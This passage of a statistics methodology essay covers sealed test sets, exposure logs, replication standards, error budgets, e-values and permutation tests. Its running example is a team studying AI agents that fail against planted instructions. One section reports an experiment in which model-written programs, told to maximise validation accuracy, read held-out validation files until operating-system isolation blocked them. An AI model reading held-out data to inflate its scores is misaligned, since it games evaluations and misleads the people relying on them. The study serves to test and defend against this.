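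One hypothesis was that an extra term in training would make enstrophy less prominent, with a drop of at least 0.20 in each of two types of network. On the sealed data, the drops were 0.34 and 0.15, so the hypothesis failed. The author had trained new networks for this test from fresh random values. The networks from the exploratory phase would have passed on the same sealed flows, with a drop of 0.26 instead of 0.15. Sealing the data would not have been enough here, because the earlier networks had helped to suggest the hypothesis.

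The third study looked for "dials", internal directions that change one property of a network's output without changing the others. The author hashed 11 networks, then opened two sealed sets of 1,007 and 300 flows once each. The design required both dials to work in at least four of five new networks. They worked in three, so the verdict was "partially supported", a label the author had defined in advance.

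One of the three networks that succeeded might not have passed if the script hadn't removed a large offset from 23% of the frames at one setting before measuring the network's output. Rerunning the test on the sealed data would have settled this, but the author declined because the set was meant to be opened only once and already had been. A check on exploratory data, which is weaker evidence, found no change in the network's classification.

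The tags show readers these distinctions. A confirmatory result follows a rule in a committed preregistration and comes from one evaluation on sealed data. An exploratory result comes from data the author used while choosing what to do next. A post hoc result comes from an analysis or interpretation chosen after seeing the results it concerns, even if the data were sealed until then. For example, a second rule for finding dials succeeded in three of the five networks, including the two where the main rule had failed. Between them, the two rules found a working dial for every network, but the author tagged this observation post hoc and left the verdict unchanged.

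The code seal mainly prevents accidents and premature tests. Anyone can regenerate the data from the published settings, so a determined researcher could read it without using the loader. The results are mild evidence that this didn't happen, because a leak would probably have favored the hypotheses, and none of the three studies found full support for them.

### AI agents with access to the files

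An AI coding agent wrote and ran the evaluation code for the fluid studies and drafted the preregistrations for the author's approval. An agent in this role is an analyst, and anything it reads can affect the analysis, just as it can when the analyst is a person. Agents also work quickly and may open hundreds of files to reach a goal.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, tested whether an operating-system barrier could keep AI-written code away from held-out data. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to train a classifier. Some prompts gave ordinary instructions, while others rewarded the model only for accuracy on the validation data and told it to load any validation or test data it could find. Every prompt included the exact location of the validation file.

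Sargsyan collected 50 programs for each prompt on each of two datasets, a private synthetic one and a public collection of wine measurements. Each program ran once with the validation file present and once in an isolated environment that contained only the exploratory data. Any program it launched there could also access only that data. Sargsyan used operating-system-level logging to record every attempt to open a file, so the measurement didn't depend on what the programs reported.

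| Prompt | Well-formed programs | Read the file without isolation | Read the file with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the validation score | 99 | 99 | 0 |

Of the 99 programs, 49 were for the synthetic data and 50 for the wine data. One more synthetic-data program failed to compile. The 99 don't show how often agents cheat, because the prompt had told the model to load the file. The 100 programs written under ordinary instructions are better evidence of that. None of them tried to open the file, though if they are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The experiment does show that having a file's location and trying to read it are not enough when the file is absent from the environment.

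Sargsyan tested the isolation barrier separately and had not yet connected it to the full research system. The barrier also can't hide public data, so a program could have rebuilt the wine dataset from a standard software library without opening the file, although none did.

An agent can also learn from held-out data without opening it, if it sees how one hypothesis scored on that data before proposing the next. To prevent this, Sargsyan's design gives every hypothesis its own portion of the validation data. The team has too few pairs to do the same. Dividing its 20 sealed pairs among five hypotheses would leave four each, too few for even a perfect score to pass. Instead, the team should let its agent work only on the discovery set, on a machine that can't access the sealed files, and have a separate process run the frozen test.

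### When someone has already looked

Drawing a new random division doesn't repair a broken seal. Suppose a team has read 20 of its 48 pairs in a pilot study, then changes the random seed and draws 20 "sealed" pairs from all 48. On average, the team will have already read about eight of them. The chance that it has read none of them is about one in five million. If the pilot used all 48 pairs, the team will have already read every pair in any new draw.

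The team should move exposed pairs to the discovery set, along with any others in the same group, and recalculate the pass bar. If a tester has opened four of the 20 sealed pairs, 16 remain. With a 2.5% limit on false positives, the bar becomes 13 hits. If the pairs are independent, the power to detect a mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% falls from 80% to 60%. That loss is substantial, but if the team kept the four pairs, it couldn't calculate its false-positive rate. If nobody knows which pairs the tester opened, the team has to treat all 20 as exposed.

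To make these decisions, the team needs an **exposure log**, a record of every earlier use or sight of an event that could have shaped the mechanism or the test. Xu and Chen keep one, and for each departure from their plan they also record the date, the reason, the rule they applied and which outputs they had seen by then. The last item matters most, because the same change is harmless before anyone has seen a result and suspect afterwards. Entries in the team's log might look like this:

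| Date | Events | Who or what had access | What they saw | Still undecided | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | All 48 failures | Program that searches the mail log | Whether the agent sent the invoices | Everything | None; nobody read a transcript |
| March 9 | Four sealed pairs | Tester repairing damaged files | The end of each transcript | Mechanism and test | Moved to discovery; bar recalculated |
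| March 17 | The other 16 sealed pairs | AI coding agent | File names and sizes | Scoring code | Disclosed; files padded to equal size |
| April 2 | The same 16 pairs | Frozen script | Complete transcripts | Nothing | Number of hits recorded; set spent |

The entry for March 17 matters because an agent that sees the sizes of both files in a pair could learn something about how the pair will score. A larger file usually means a longer run, and longer runs leave room for longer gaps.

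The log should also identify each event by a hash of its file, so that a renamed copy isn't mistaken for a new event. It should list earlier projects, publications and uploads that included the event, and the version of any AI model that had access to it. It should also record failed attempts to open the sealed set, since an error message may have revealed something about the contents. The team should start the log before it collects its first failure, because people soon forget which transcripts they glanced at.

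## What counts as replication, and when may the reserve be opened?

The team with the 48 matched pairs has read 20 of them, sealed 20 and kept 8 in reserve. Its mechanism scored 15 hits out of 20 in the discovery set. Before running the scoring script on the sealed pairs, the team must write down which results will count as success and what it will do after each possible result. Otherwise it could call 13 hits a replication in the same direction, or blame a score of 14 on one odd transcript. The figures in this example again come from binomial calculations that assume independent pairs.

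### What the team freezes

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | A script finds the agent's last restatement of its task and counts the words from there to the planted instruction |
| Marker and threshold | A hit if the failed run has the larger count; differences under 10 words are ties, settled by a coin toss with a fixed seed |
| Exclusions | Pairs in which either log is damaged before the planted instruction |
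| Control comparison | The same pairs, scored on the total number of words before the planted instruction |
| Pass bar | 15 hits out of 20, with a separate bar for each smaller number of pairs |
| Unscoreable pairs | Count as misses |
| Response to each outcome | What the team will claim, and whether it will open the reserve |

The team needs to set a minimum number of hits for each possible number of pairs, because excluding a pair changes the odds of passing by luck. If one of 20 pairs is excluded, 14 or more hits out of 19 would happen by luck 3.2% of the time, which is above the 2.5% limit. The minimum therefore stays at 15, and the power to detect a mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% falls from 80% to 67%.

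The team also has to decide how to count pairs that can't be scored. Suppose the script can't find any restatement in two of the pairs, and the mechanism gets 14 hits on the other 18. If the team drops the two pairs, the mechanism passes, because 14 out of 18 happens by luck only 1.5% of the time. If it counts them as misses, the score is 14 out of 20 and the mechanism fails. Either rule is reasonable only if the team picks it before it knows the score. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fast AI model could tell cyberattacks on water networks from ordinary faults. They counted every unreadable answer as wrong and never asked a model again in the hope of a better one.

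The control comparison is included because another marker might sort the pairs just as well. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. The cause was a sentence added to the question saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal activity that tracked this option. Changing the activity along this direction had a larger effect than changing it along a comparable random one. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. The result would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only control.

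The team's rival marker is length, since long runs leave room for long gaps. The two markers will agree on most pairs, so only the pairs where they disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on 6 pairs, the gap has to be right on all 6 to beat length convincingly, because it would get at least 5 right by luck 11% of the time. The team should therefore state in advance that if length also reaches 15 hits and the disagreements don't show which marker is better, it will claim only that long gaps or long runs are associated with failure.

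### Four standards of success

Researchers use several definitions of replication. The loosest requires only that the sealed result point in the same direction as the discovery result, which here means at least 11 hits. A stricter definition requires significance on the sealed data alone. An even stricter one requires the confidence interval to exclude every effect too small to matter, so if the team considers a hit rate of 60% trivial, the whole interval has to lie above 60%. Another definition requires consistency with the discovery estimate, for example that the sealed interval contain the discovery rate of 75%.

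| Standard | Hits needed out of 20 | 13 hits | 15 hits | 18 hits | Worthless mechanism passes | 80% mechanism passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 11 or more | Pass | Pass | Pass | 41% | 99.7% |
| Significance at 2.5% | 15 or more | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2.1% | 80% |
| Interval above 60% | 17 or more | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.1% | 41% |
| Interval contains 75% | 11 to 18 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 41% | 93% |

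The Clopper–Pearson intervals run from 41% to 85% for 13 hits, from 51% to 91% for 15, and from 68% to 99% for 18.

Only 18 hits meets all four standards. A result of 13 hits is in the right direction and consistent with the discovery estimate, but a coin would do at least as well 13% of the time. With 15 hits, the mechanism has beaten a coin, though its true hit rate could still be only trivially better than chance.

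Consistency is a poor standard for a set this small. It accepts two in five worthless mechanisms, and it rejects scores of 19 and 20 because their intervals lie entirely above 75%. A version that allows for uncertainty in both scores is even more lenient. A sealed score of 8 would not differ significantly from a discovery score of 15 by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. With large sets, consistency becomes too strict, because the winner's curse inflates the discovery estimate and a real but weaker mechanism will fail to match it.

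The two sets must also be alike for their results to be comparable. In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues applied the same intervention to correct answers from both batches. In one model, it reversed 4 of 33 correct minus signs in the discovery batch and 70 of 93 in the held-out batch. They had selected the discovery cases to find the relevant layers, not at random, so there was little reason to expect equal rates.

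The team should use significance on the sealed data as its pass criterion and report the interval beside it. If it wants to claim that the mechanism is strong enough to matter, it should freeze the third standard instead and accept that a mechanism with an 80% hit rate will usually fail that standard.

### Failed or unresolved?

If the true hit rate is 80%, a score of 11 or less happens only 1% of the time, so it is good evidence against a mechanism that strong. A score of 12 or less happens 3.2% of the time, which is too often to rule out 80% at the 2.5% level. The team can therefore set three verdicts in advance: replicated at 15 or more, inconclusive from 12 to 14, and evidence against an 80% hit rate at 11 or less.

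| Hits out of 20 | Verdict | Worthless mechanism | True hit rate of 70% | True hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | Replicated | 2% | 42% | 80% |
| 12 to 14 | Unresolved | 23% | 47% | 19% |
| 11 or fewer | Failed, for a hit rate of 80% | 75% | 11% | 1% |

Thirteen hits out of 20 are almost equally likely from coin flips (7.4%) and from a mechanism with an 80% hit rate (5.5%), so they provide hardly any evidence either way. Researchers who report a failed replication also have to specify the hit rate they are ruling out, because a mechanism with a 70% hit rate will score 11 or fewer one time in nine.

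Eftekharizadeh is more cautious and treats every negative result as "not established", since the cause could have acted by a route that the test didn't cover. That suits a search for any influence, however weak. The team has proposed a particular marker and strength, so it can conclude more from a very low score.

A test can also be uninformative because it didn't run properly. If a software error makes half the pairs unscoreable, counting them as misses would produce a "failure" unrelated to the mechanism. The freeze should include a minimum number of scoreable pairs, much as Khurdi set a minimum number of damaging cases, and a rule that the test is void if it falls short.

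### Twenty-three predictions out of twenty-nine

Agarwal and colleagues froze a set of predictions. They had found where five language models commit to a plus or minus sign, and they wanted to know whether intervening there would change the sign. Their discovery set had 1,000 cases, and their held-out set had 2,253 from separate batches of new problems. Both sets included errors and correct solutions. The researchers used the discovery set to choose the layers, the intervention and the thresholds for passing, and allowed themselves one test on the held-out set. They could restart the test if it crashed, but not if they disliked the result.

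The researchers froze the criteria separately for each model, between August 31 and September 15, 2026. Each freeze included the numerical bars, the held-out files and the list of layers to test. Six predictions for each of five models would have produced 30 verdicts, but the researchers withdrew one bar on the day they froze it, before measuring anything. They reported all 29 remaining verdicts: 23 confirmed, 5 near-misses and 1 clear miss.

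Four of the near-misses came from one model, Gemma. The discovery data had pointed to layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60. The researchers scored the layers they had frozen and accepted the worse result. They also predicted failures. For another model, Phi-4, they predicted that the intervention would change at most 10% of the wrong signs, and it changed 6 of 145, or 4%. If they had predicted only "no effect", readers could have disagreed about whether 4% counted as an effect.

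The total of 23 combines verdicts of different strength. One is for an intervention that the researchers added after the freeze and labelled exploratory, so the strict count is 22 out of 28. Some bars required only that an average effect have the predicted sign, while others required a minimum share of signs to change. In both Gemma and Qwen, a predicted ordering was reversed at two layers and held only at a third, yet Gemma's result was labelled a near-miss and Qwen's a miss. The five models also aren't five independent tests of one prediction, because the researchers ran them in sequence and used earlier results to set later bars. These differences don't undermine the individual results, which readers can check against the frozen bars, but they make the fraction alone hard to interpret.

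### When to open the reserve

The team opens the reserve only if a condition in its freeze arises. There are three good ones.

After a failure, the team may revise its mechanism and need new pairs to test the revision.

A reviewer may also dispute the scoring. Suppose the mechanism gets 15 hits, but the reviewer objects that a passing mention in the agent's plan isn't a restatement, and the reviewer's rule gives 13. The sealed pairs can't settle this, because each side now knows which rule it prefers. The two sides can agree on a rule, freeze it and run it once on the reserve. If instead a bug made the script depart from the written rule, the team can fix it, rerun the script on the sealed pairs and report both scores.

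Finally, the team may want a second confirmation before it does something expensive, such as redesigning the agent.

If replication requires at least 7 hits on the 8 reserve pairs, an effect with a true hit rate of 80% will pass only 50% of the time, and the false-positive rate is 3.5%. Requiring all 8 hits lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4%.

### Why a failed set becomes discovery data

After a failure, the team will naturally read the sealed transcripts to see what went wrong. Suppose the test produces 11 hits and nine misses. The team notices that in five of the misses the agent restated its task inside a table, which the script ignored. It changes the script, and the score rises to 16. The new rule may be better, but the team chose it because it fitted these pairs, so the 16 hits are a discovery result.

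Mu and colleagues applied this principle in successive sealed rounds. Their fast model, Jev, sorted six-hour records from a simulated water network into four causes: cyberattack, physical fault, normal change in operation or faulty sensor. They froze each round's design before generating its sealed records. A script analysed each sealed set once and was written not to overwrite its output. Later rounds used the set only as development data.

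They used the round-2 records to design two ways of combining Jev with another judge. The first accepted Jev's verdict whenever it was "harmless" and used a hand-written set of rules for the other records. On the sets from rounds 2 and 3, it scored on average 0.047 above the rules alone and 0.049 above Jev alone, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the four causes equally. On two fresh sets in round 4, it scored 0.001 below the rules and 0.035 below Jev. The combination had also done well on the round-3 sets, but a sealed test of Jev and the rules had already used those sets, so its verdicts on them weren't new.

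The second combination accepted a harmless verdict only when the rules agreed, and sent all other records to a slower language model. Its gain held up on the fresh sets, where it scored 0.011 and 0.016 higher than the language model alone and left that model 35% and 38% fewer records to process. The researchers needed the fresh sets to tell which of the two combinations' gains was real.

They were also strict when a test missed its threshold. When they moved the second combination to another water network, one test gave a p-value of 0.0117, above the 0.0083 required by their correction for eight planned tests. They had since excluded the data for four of the eight, and correcting for only the remaining four would have let the test pass, since the strictest threshold would then have been 0.0125. They kept the original correction and reported the test as not met. They were less careful in the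 abstract, where they report that the combination stayed within the permitted margin on all four sets from the new networks. This is true of the confidence intervals, but they don't mention the missed test there.

Mu and colleagues could simulate 400 new records for a round, whereas the team has only 8 pairs left. After a failed test, the team can learn from 40 pairs. Under the earlier assumptions, this raises its chance of picking a true 80% mechanism out of 20 candidates from 76% to over 95%. But the mechanism would then pass the reserve test only half the time, unless the team had added new failures to the reserve.

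### Dividing the error budget

If the team gives itself a second chance after a failure, a worthless idea gets two chances to pass by luck. With a bar of 15 out of 20 on the sealed pairs and 7 out of 8 on the reserve, the overall false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.021) × (1 − 0.035) ≈ 5.5%

To prevent this, the team can set a total error budget in advance and divide it between the two tests. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of their false-positive rates. If the total is 2.5% and the sealed test uses 2.1%, the remaining 0.4% is just enough for a test that requires a perfect score on the reserve. This limit holds even if the sealed results suggested the revised mechanism, as long as the team tests only one revision. If it tests five, it has to split the 0.4% among them, and even a perfect score on 8 pairs isn't enough.

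| Plan | False-positive rate | Power at a true hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test only, 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 80% |
| After a failure, 7 of 8 in the reserve | 5.5% | 90% |
| After a failure, 8 of 8 in the reserve | 2.5% | 84% |
| After a failure, 21 of all 28 pairs combined | 2.2% | 87% |
| Both required, 15 of 20 and 7 of 8 | 0.07% | 40% |

The power figures assume that the mechanism in each test has an 80% hit rate. If the first mechanism was worthless and only the revision is true, the revision's chance of passing is the power of the reserve test alone.

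Combining all 28 pairs is the better second chance when the mechanism hasn't changed. It has a lower false-positive rate and more power than requiring a perfect reserve score. The team would open the reserve only after 13 or 14 hits, since a lower score can't bring the total to 21. The team must plan the combined test in advance, and it can't use the combined score for a revised mechanism, because the revision was based partly on the sealed pairs.

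Requiring both passes makes a false claim very unlikely, but a true mechanism then fails 60% of the time. The requirement is worthwhile only if acting on a false mechanism would do much more harm than missing a true one.

### Accumulating evidence with e-values

An error budget works when the team knows how many tests it will run. If failures keep arriving and the team wants to update its conclusion whenever it has a few more, it can use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a series of fair bets.

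The team starts with one unit of money and bets on each pair as if the hit rate were 80%. A hit multiplies its money by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the mechanism is worthless, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the team can't expect to gain. After h hits and m misses it has

E = 1.6^h × 0.4^m

An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the mechanism is worthless. In that case, the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40 (2.5%), even if the team checks after every pair and stops whenever it likes.

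With 13 hits out of 20, E is 0.74, which is below its starting value of 1. With 15 hits it is 11.8, and with 18 it is 756. Fifteen hits pass the ordinary test, but an E of 11.8 is well short of the required 40, which takes 16 hits. Requiring the extra hit lowers power on the sealed pairs from 80% to 63%. But a team with 15 hits can carry its E of 11.8 forward to the reserve. Seven hits out of 8 there would multiply it by 10.7, for a total of 127, and the team could add failures collected next year to the same calculation.

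The team has to fix each bet before it sees the pair, and it can't switch between this method and the ordinary test after seeing the score. If the team revises the mechanism, the score starts again from 1, using only pairs that were not used in the revision.

### Can a sealed set be used repeatedly?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a way to test many hypotheses on the same held-out data. Analysts may study the training data freely, but an algorithm called Thresholdout controls their access to the rest, the holdout. It works as follows:

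1. The analyst submits a function that gives each record a value between 0 and 1. For the team, this would be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.
2. The algorithm calculates the function's average on the training data and on the holdout.
3. It compares the difference between the averages with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
4. If the difference is small, it only confirms that the averages agree.
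5. If the difference is large, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts this answer from a limited budget. (The paper's introduction describes the noisy value as the training average, but the algorithm uses the holdout average.)

The noise prevents any single record from affecting the answers much, a property known as differential privacy. Analysts therefore learn little about chance patterns in the holdout and can't fit their next hypothesis to them. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly with the square of its size. He considers preregistration too restrictive for most modern data analysis, which proceeds by trial and error.

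That objection is fair when data are plentiful, but the method breaks down with a few dozen events. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) gives a simple version that adds noise to every answer. For ℓ questions about n records, the noise has a standard deviation of about √ℓ/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Taken at face value, this means 100 questions about 10,000 records require noise of 0.1 percentage points, which is negligible. Five questions about 20 pairs require noise of 11 points, as much as the ordinary sampling error of a 50% hit rate on 20 pairs. To keep false positives at 2.5%, the team would have to raise its passing threshold to about 81%, and a mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% would pass less than half the time.

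Thresholdout uses less noise because it often only confirms the discovery score, but the team has to choose a threshold for agreement. For a true mechanism with an expected score of 80%, the difference between scores on two sets of 20 pairs has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the threshold would have to be around 25 points to let nearly all such mechanisms through. A worthless mechanism that scored 75% in discovery and 50% on the sealed pairs would then be borderline. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) makes the general point that the reusable holdout builds the uncertainty of a small sample into the procedure, by limiting the precision of its conclusions, rather than removing it.

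De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, also object that answering more questions requires more noise, which eventually hides the signal. Their alternative adds no noise and stops answering when it can no longer guarantee accuracy. They report that it needs a far smaller holdout than the method of Dwork and colleagues. It still would not help the team, because with 20 pairs and a 2.5% risk of error, its basic formula gives a margin of at least √(ln 40 / 40), or 30 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between a coin and an 80% mechanism.

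A second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, adapts better to small sets. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout without adding noise, which works because a few such answers reveal little. Suppose an outside custodian runs the team's frozen script on the sealed pairs and returns only "pass" or "fail". If the answer is "fail", the team revises its mechanism using only the discovery pairs and submits it for a second test on the same 20 sealed pairs. The team would have proposed the same revision after any failing score, so the two tests' false-positive rates add up. With a passing score of 15 on the first test and 17 on the second, the total is 2.2%. A revision with a true rate of 80% would pass the second test 41% of the time, but would get a perfect score on the reserve only 17% of the time.

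This departs from the rule of one test per sealed set and has a known downside. It works only if nobody on the team learns the score or reads a sealed transcript, so the team has to revise its mechanism without knowing whether the first version got 14 hits or 6.

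## Does splitting waste scarce data?

If the team had written down its 20 candidates before reading anything, it could have tested them all on the 40 pairs outside the reserve. A true mechanism with an 80% hit rate would then pass 84% of the time, against 61% with the even split, so splitting more than doubles the chance of missing it, from 16% to 39%. (These are again binomial calculations for independent pairs.)

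### Correcting for a known number of candidates

The 84% comes from a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate equally among the tests. This keeps the total rate within the limit however much the candidates overlap. With a limit of 2.5% and 20 candidates, each candidate may pass by luck at most 0.125% of the time. On 40 pairs, a worthless mechanism gets 29 or more hits 0.32% of the time and 30 or more 0.11% of the time. The bar is therefore 30 hits, which gives a total false-positive rate of at most 20 × 0.11%, or 2.2%.

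Correcting for the number of candidates raises the required score only modestly, because high scores quickly become very rare by chance. On 40 pairs, a single candidate needs 27 hits, 20 candidates need 30, and 1,000 candidates need 33. Splitting reduces statistical power more, because it leaves only half the pairs for choosing a candidate and half for testing it.

| Candidates | Bar on all 40 pairs | Power with the correction | Success with the best split |
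|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 91% | 75% |
| 20 | 30 | 84% | 62% |
| 100 | 32 | 59% | 46% |

If the team gave up its reserve as well, the comparison for 20 candidates would be 92% against 73%.

### Joint analysis in genetics

Geneticists have raised the same objection to separate replication. In a two-stage study, they measure many variants in some of their subjects, then measure only the promising variants in the rest. They can test the second group alone, or combine both groups and apply a stricter threshold. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010), citing 2006 work by Skol and colleagues, reports that the combined analysis is more powerful. The combined analysis uses the strength of each first-stage association, while separate replication uses only the fact that the association passed the first stage.

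In the team's case, a mechanism that scores 18 out of 20 in discovery and 12 out of 20 on the sealed pairs fails the sealed test, which requires 15. But its combined score of 30 out of 40 passes the test corrected for 20 candidates.

A joint analysis needs the stricter threshold because the data that selected the genes are also part of the final test. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes a design with 3,205 genes, two samples of equal size and a first-stage threshold of 1%. About 32 genes with no real effect would pass the first stage by chance. A separate replication has to correct only for the genes that pass, but a joint analysis has to correct for all 3,205. Skol and colleagues showed that this correction approximately preserves the overall false-positive rate. The first stage can be quite sensitive even with few subjects. The gene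 *FLT1* passed it in 97.5% of repeated datasets with a sample of only 349.

Joint analysis is more efficient for discovery, but it leaves no independent data for replication. It also requires knowing the number of tests, which is 3,205 here. Geneticists know that number because they decide which genes to test before they look at the results.

### Bootstrap validation in medicine

Medical statisticians object instead that splitting gives poor estimates of how well a model predicts. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, drew samples of 572 to 9,165 from a dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients. They used eight predictors to model death within 30 days, and checked each validation method's estimate against the model's performance on the patients left out of the sample. Splitting gave estimates that were too pessimistic and varied widely, and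 the researchers recommended the bootstrap.

Austin and Steyerberg, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, measured more precisely how much is lost by splitting data. They used a model with ten predictors and records of 16,237 patients with heart failure, of whom 5,181 died within a year. Their measure was the c-statistic, which considers every possible pair of one patient who died and one who survived, and is the proportion of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. It resembles the team's hit rate, except that it compares every event with every non-event.

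The bootstrap corrects a score as follows:

1. Fit the model on the whole sample and record its score there.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all.
3. Repeat every step of the modelling on the new sample, and score the resulting model on both samples.
4. Subtract its score on the original sample from its score on the new one. The difference estimates how much fitting inflates a score.
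5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 100 times, and subtract the average difference from the score in step 1.

Austin and Steyerberg ran 1,000 trials at each sample size. With ten deaths per predictor, the uncorrected score averaged 0.763, while the model's true score on other patients was 0.725. The bootstrap estimate was off by about 0.004. Splitting the data in half did about as much harm as discarding half the patients. It gave scores that were too low by 0.034 with five deaths per predictor and by 0.009 with 20. Its estimates varied the most, and its overall error was larger than that of the uncorrected score.

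Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the team. Splitting made the clinical models look worse because researchers estimated their coefficients from half the data, although they would publish a model fitted to all of it. The team's marker has no coefficients, and the team will publish the same version it scores on the sealed pairs, so the sealed hit rate isn't biased downwards. The hit rate is still as variable as any result on 20 pairs.

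Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, is harsher about very small test sets. One leukaemia study he discusses developed a model on 44 patients and validated it on ten, three of whom relapsed. The model perfectly separated those three from the other seven. In 100,000 simulated validations of the same size, a model with a true c-statistic of only 0.7 achieved perfect separation 6% of the time and did worse than chance 15% of the time. Steyerberg calls such a validation window-dressing. He recommends at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and treating smaller studies as exploratory.

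Steyerberg is right that three relapses can't show how good a model is. But a worthless model would perfectly separate the three patients who relapsed from the seven others only one time in 120, so the result was fairly good evidence against luck. His minimum of 100 events gives an estimate accurate to within about 0.05, whereas the team's 20 sealed pairs are meant only to show whether its mechanism does better than chance. His objection still applies if the team wants to claim that the mechanism has a particular strength. He gives the example of a 70-gene test for breast cancer, developed on 78 patients and validated on 19. It first appeared to identify an 18-fold difference in risk, but later studies of 295 and 6,693 women put the difference at 5.1-fold and 2.4-fold.

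### Can anyone count or repeat a reading?

The usual defence of splitting is that a person reading transcripts does not count the candidate hypotheses or repeat the whole search on each new sample. Bonferroni correction and joint analysis require the count, and the bootstrap requires the repeated searches.

The first half of this defence is sound. The team rarely knows how many candidates it considered, and undercounting them raises the risk of a false positive. If it corrects for 20 but really considered 200 independent ones, the chance that at least one worthless candidate gets 30 hits is 20%. Correcting for 1,000 would guard against this, but it would raise the threshold to 33 hits, which a true 80% mechanism reaches only 44% of the time. A team that really considered about 20 would do better to split the data.

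No correction can cover everything the team might have written. A perfect score on 40 pairs happens by luck about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so it stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for at most about 27 billion candidates. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word strings. Few of them describe sensible mechanisms, but nobody can say how many.

Repeating the search is also difficult. Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge, following Picard and Berk, that a bootstrap can't easily reproduce steps that depend on human judgement, such as deciding how to treat a variable after looking at a graph. They avoided the problem by fixing their ten predictors in advance. *Internal and external validation of predictive models* (2003) allowed more searching. Its simulation was based on 555 children with fever, of whom 120 had bacterial infections, and its models used the statistically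 significant predictors from a set of 57. A program can repeat that selection because it follows a rule.

The team can't reread 40 transcripts as if for the first time. It could in principle recruit new readers, give each the same transcripts with some of the labels swapped, and see how good a mechanism each one finds. To make the comparison fair, it would have to choose its own reader at random from the same group. If one reading takes three days, 39 of them would take 117 working days, and few teams will do this with people. But if a language model reads the transcripts and proposes the mechanisms, the team can easily run it 39 more times.

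### Rerunning the search on shuffled labels

Suppose a program carries out the whole search, from reading the transcripts to choosing the best marker. The team can then use all 40 pairs for both finding and testing, without counting the candidates. This is a permutation test:

1. Cut every transcript off at the planted instruction and store the labels separately.
2. Freeze the search, including the language model, its prompts, its budget and its rule for stopping.
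3. Run the search with the real labels and record the best marker's score.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the labels of the two runs, so that the run that resisted the attack now counts as the failure.
5. Run the entire search again with these labels, starting from nothing, and record the score of the best marker it finds this time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 39 times.
7. Count the shuffled searches that scored at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by the total number of searches, including the real one. The result is the p-value.

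If nothing in the transcripts is related to failure, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle, so the real search is equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking. With 39 shuffles, it has at most a one in 40 chance of beating all the others, so the false-positive rate is at most 2.5%. This holds however many markers the program considered, because it could consider just as many in every shuffled run.

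The team must rerun the whole search each time it shuffles the labels. If it keeps the marker it found with the real labels and uses the shuffled labels only for scoring, it gets the ordinary coin-toss probability again. For a marker with 31 hits out of 40, that is 0.03%, no matter how many candidates the program tried first.

When several pairs come from the same session, the team should toss one coin for that session and swap all of its pairs or none, which preserves any resemblance among them. Twelve sessions give 4,096 possible arrangements, which is enough. Five sessions give only 32, so the smallest possible p-value is 3.1%.

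The program also mustn't be able to distinguish real labels from shuffled ones. If it has a log of the real run, or its training data included the failures, it might search less thoroughly on the shuffled labels and make the real result look exceptional. The team mustn't improve the prompts after seeing the real result either, because that would add a human search that the shuffled runs don't repeat.

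With 20 independent candidate markers, the permutation test requires 30 hits, the same as Bonferroni. Its advantage grows when candidates overlap, because the best of many similar markers seldom scores much higher than a single one.

*Comparing three learn-then-test paradigms in a multivariate normal means problem* (Chakraborty, Lee and Katsevich, 2026) mathematically compares this general approach with splitting. In the problem it analyzes, researchers test many hypotheses whose true effects share a direction, which they have to learn from the data. The most powerful method learns and tests on all the data, then corrects for the reuse by resampling. A method that mixes artificial null data with the real data ranks second, and splitting is the least powerful.

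Their formulas show why. If a share π of the data goes to learning, the signal available for learning shrinks by a factor of √π and the signal available for testing by √(1 − π). In one of their two cases, the best share works out as

π = 1 / (1 + √(1 + a))

where a is larger when the direction is easier to learn. When learning is very hard, the best division is half and half, and the signal in the final test is about half as strong as it would be with all the data. The results apply to large collections of bell-curve measurements, and the resampling method used knowledge of the true distribution that researchers wouldn't have, although a more realistic version had similar power. They support the general ranking but can't supply a figure for 40 pairs.

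### A search that raises its own bar

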